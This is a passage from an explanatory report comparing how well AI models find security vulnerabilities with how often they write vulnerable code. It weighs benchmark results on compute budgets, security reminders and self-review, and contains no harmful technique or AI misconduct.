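The answers to that question also show that models can often detect flaws in their own code, though the test did not measure false alarms. McAleese and colleagues provide some support for this using CriticGPT, which started from the same trained model as ChatGPT. On code containing ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. But this figure measures preference, not how many errors each critique caught.

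A different model might review code better than the model that wrote it, because it might not share the first model's mistaken beliefs, such as a belief that an unsafe YAML parser is harmless. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues is weak evidence for this. Its six models together solved far more tasks securely than the best one did alone, but six attempts at each task would help a single model too. Settling the question would require two models to each review the same set of code, written by both models and including some code with no flaws.

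### Good finders that write insecure code

AI systems now find vulnerabilities in mature programs such as curl. Yet when Wu and colleagues tested six leading models, three quarters of the working code the models wrote was vulnerable. These results are compatible, partly because finding vulnerabilities and writing secure code have different requirements.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws and a model has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, the model will find at least one flaw 88 per cent of the time. If the same model writes a program with 20 places where it could make a security mistake, and gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will also make at least one mistake 88 per cent of the time. The model therefore looks skilled at finding flaws and careless at writing code, even though it misses 90 per cent of the flaws and avoids 90 per cent of the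 possible mistakes.

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that a finder can choose its target and a laboratory can choose which successes to announce, while a writer who must fill one particular gap in a program has no such choice. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 repaired some flaw in 66 per cent of programs but the intended one in only 22 per cent.

The task also directs a model's attention. A model asked to find vulnerabilities has only that goal, whereas a coding agent has many functional requirements to meet, and its instructions often don't mention security. Wu and colleagues nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate with a one-sentence security reminder, but a similar reminder helped much less in Kabanov's tests, so stating the goal explains only part of the difference.

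More computing power helps finders. Claude Opus 4.5 found and repaired a flaw in 0.4 per cent of the programs with a budget of $1, in 19.2 per cent with $10, and in 34.1 per cent with no cost limit. Shi and colleagues describe the returns as diminishing, which is true of most of the models they tested, but without a cost limit Opus 4.5 improved by 9 percentage points between 30 and 60 minutes and by 11 between 60 and 90.

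At the median program size, $10 comes to less than two cents per thousand lines, so an agent can examine only a few places closely. Finders therefore do not necessarily spend more per line than writers do. Agents that searched for particular patterns did better than those that read whole files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 10.6 per cent of programs with a framework that searched and 5.4 per cent with one that read whole files, although the frameworks also differed in other ways.

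Extra computing power does not seem to help a model write secure code when it has no security goal. In Kabanov's small check, the models' code was no more secure at their maximum effort setting. The model that uses the most tokens also does not necessarily find the most flaws. In Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, GPT-6 Sol scored 78 per cent with 3.5 million tokens per task, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 75 per cent with 19.5 million.

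Finders also get more useful feedback than coding agents do. When a finder's guess is wrong, the program keeps running and the agent can try again, but a coding agent that writes a vulnerable function stops because the functional tests pass. Kimi-K3's settings importer, for example, passed all of the model's own checks despite being vulnerable.

These explanations overlap, and most of the comparisons change several conditions at once. Wu and colleagues' scenarios could be used to separate the explanations. Each model would write the missing function and, in a separate session, review the original vulnerable version and the repaired one, with the same number of tokens for each job. If a model reliably distinguished the two versions but still wrote the vulnerable one itself, it would have the necessary knowledge and lack only a reason to use it when writing code. If it could not distinguish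 them, its success at finding vulnerabilities in other programs would be due more to choosing its targets.
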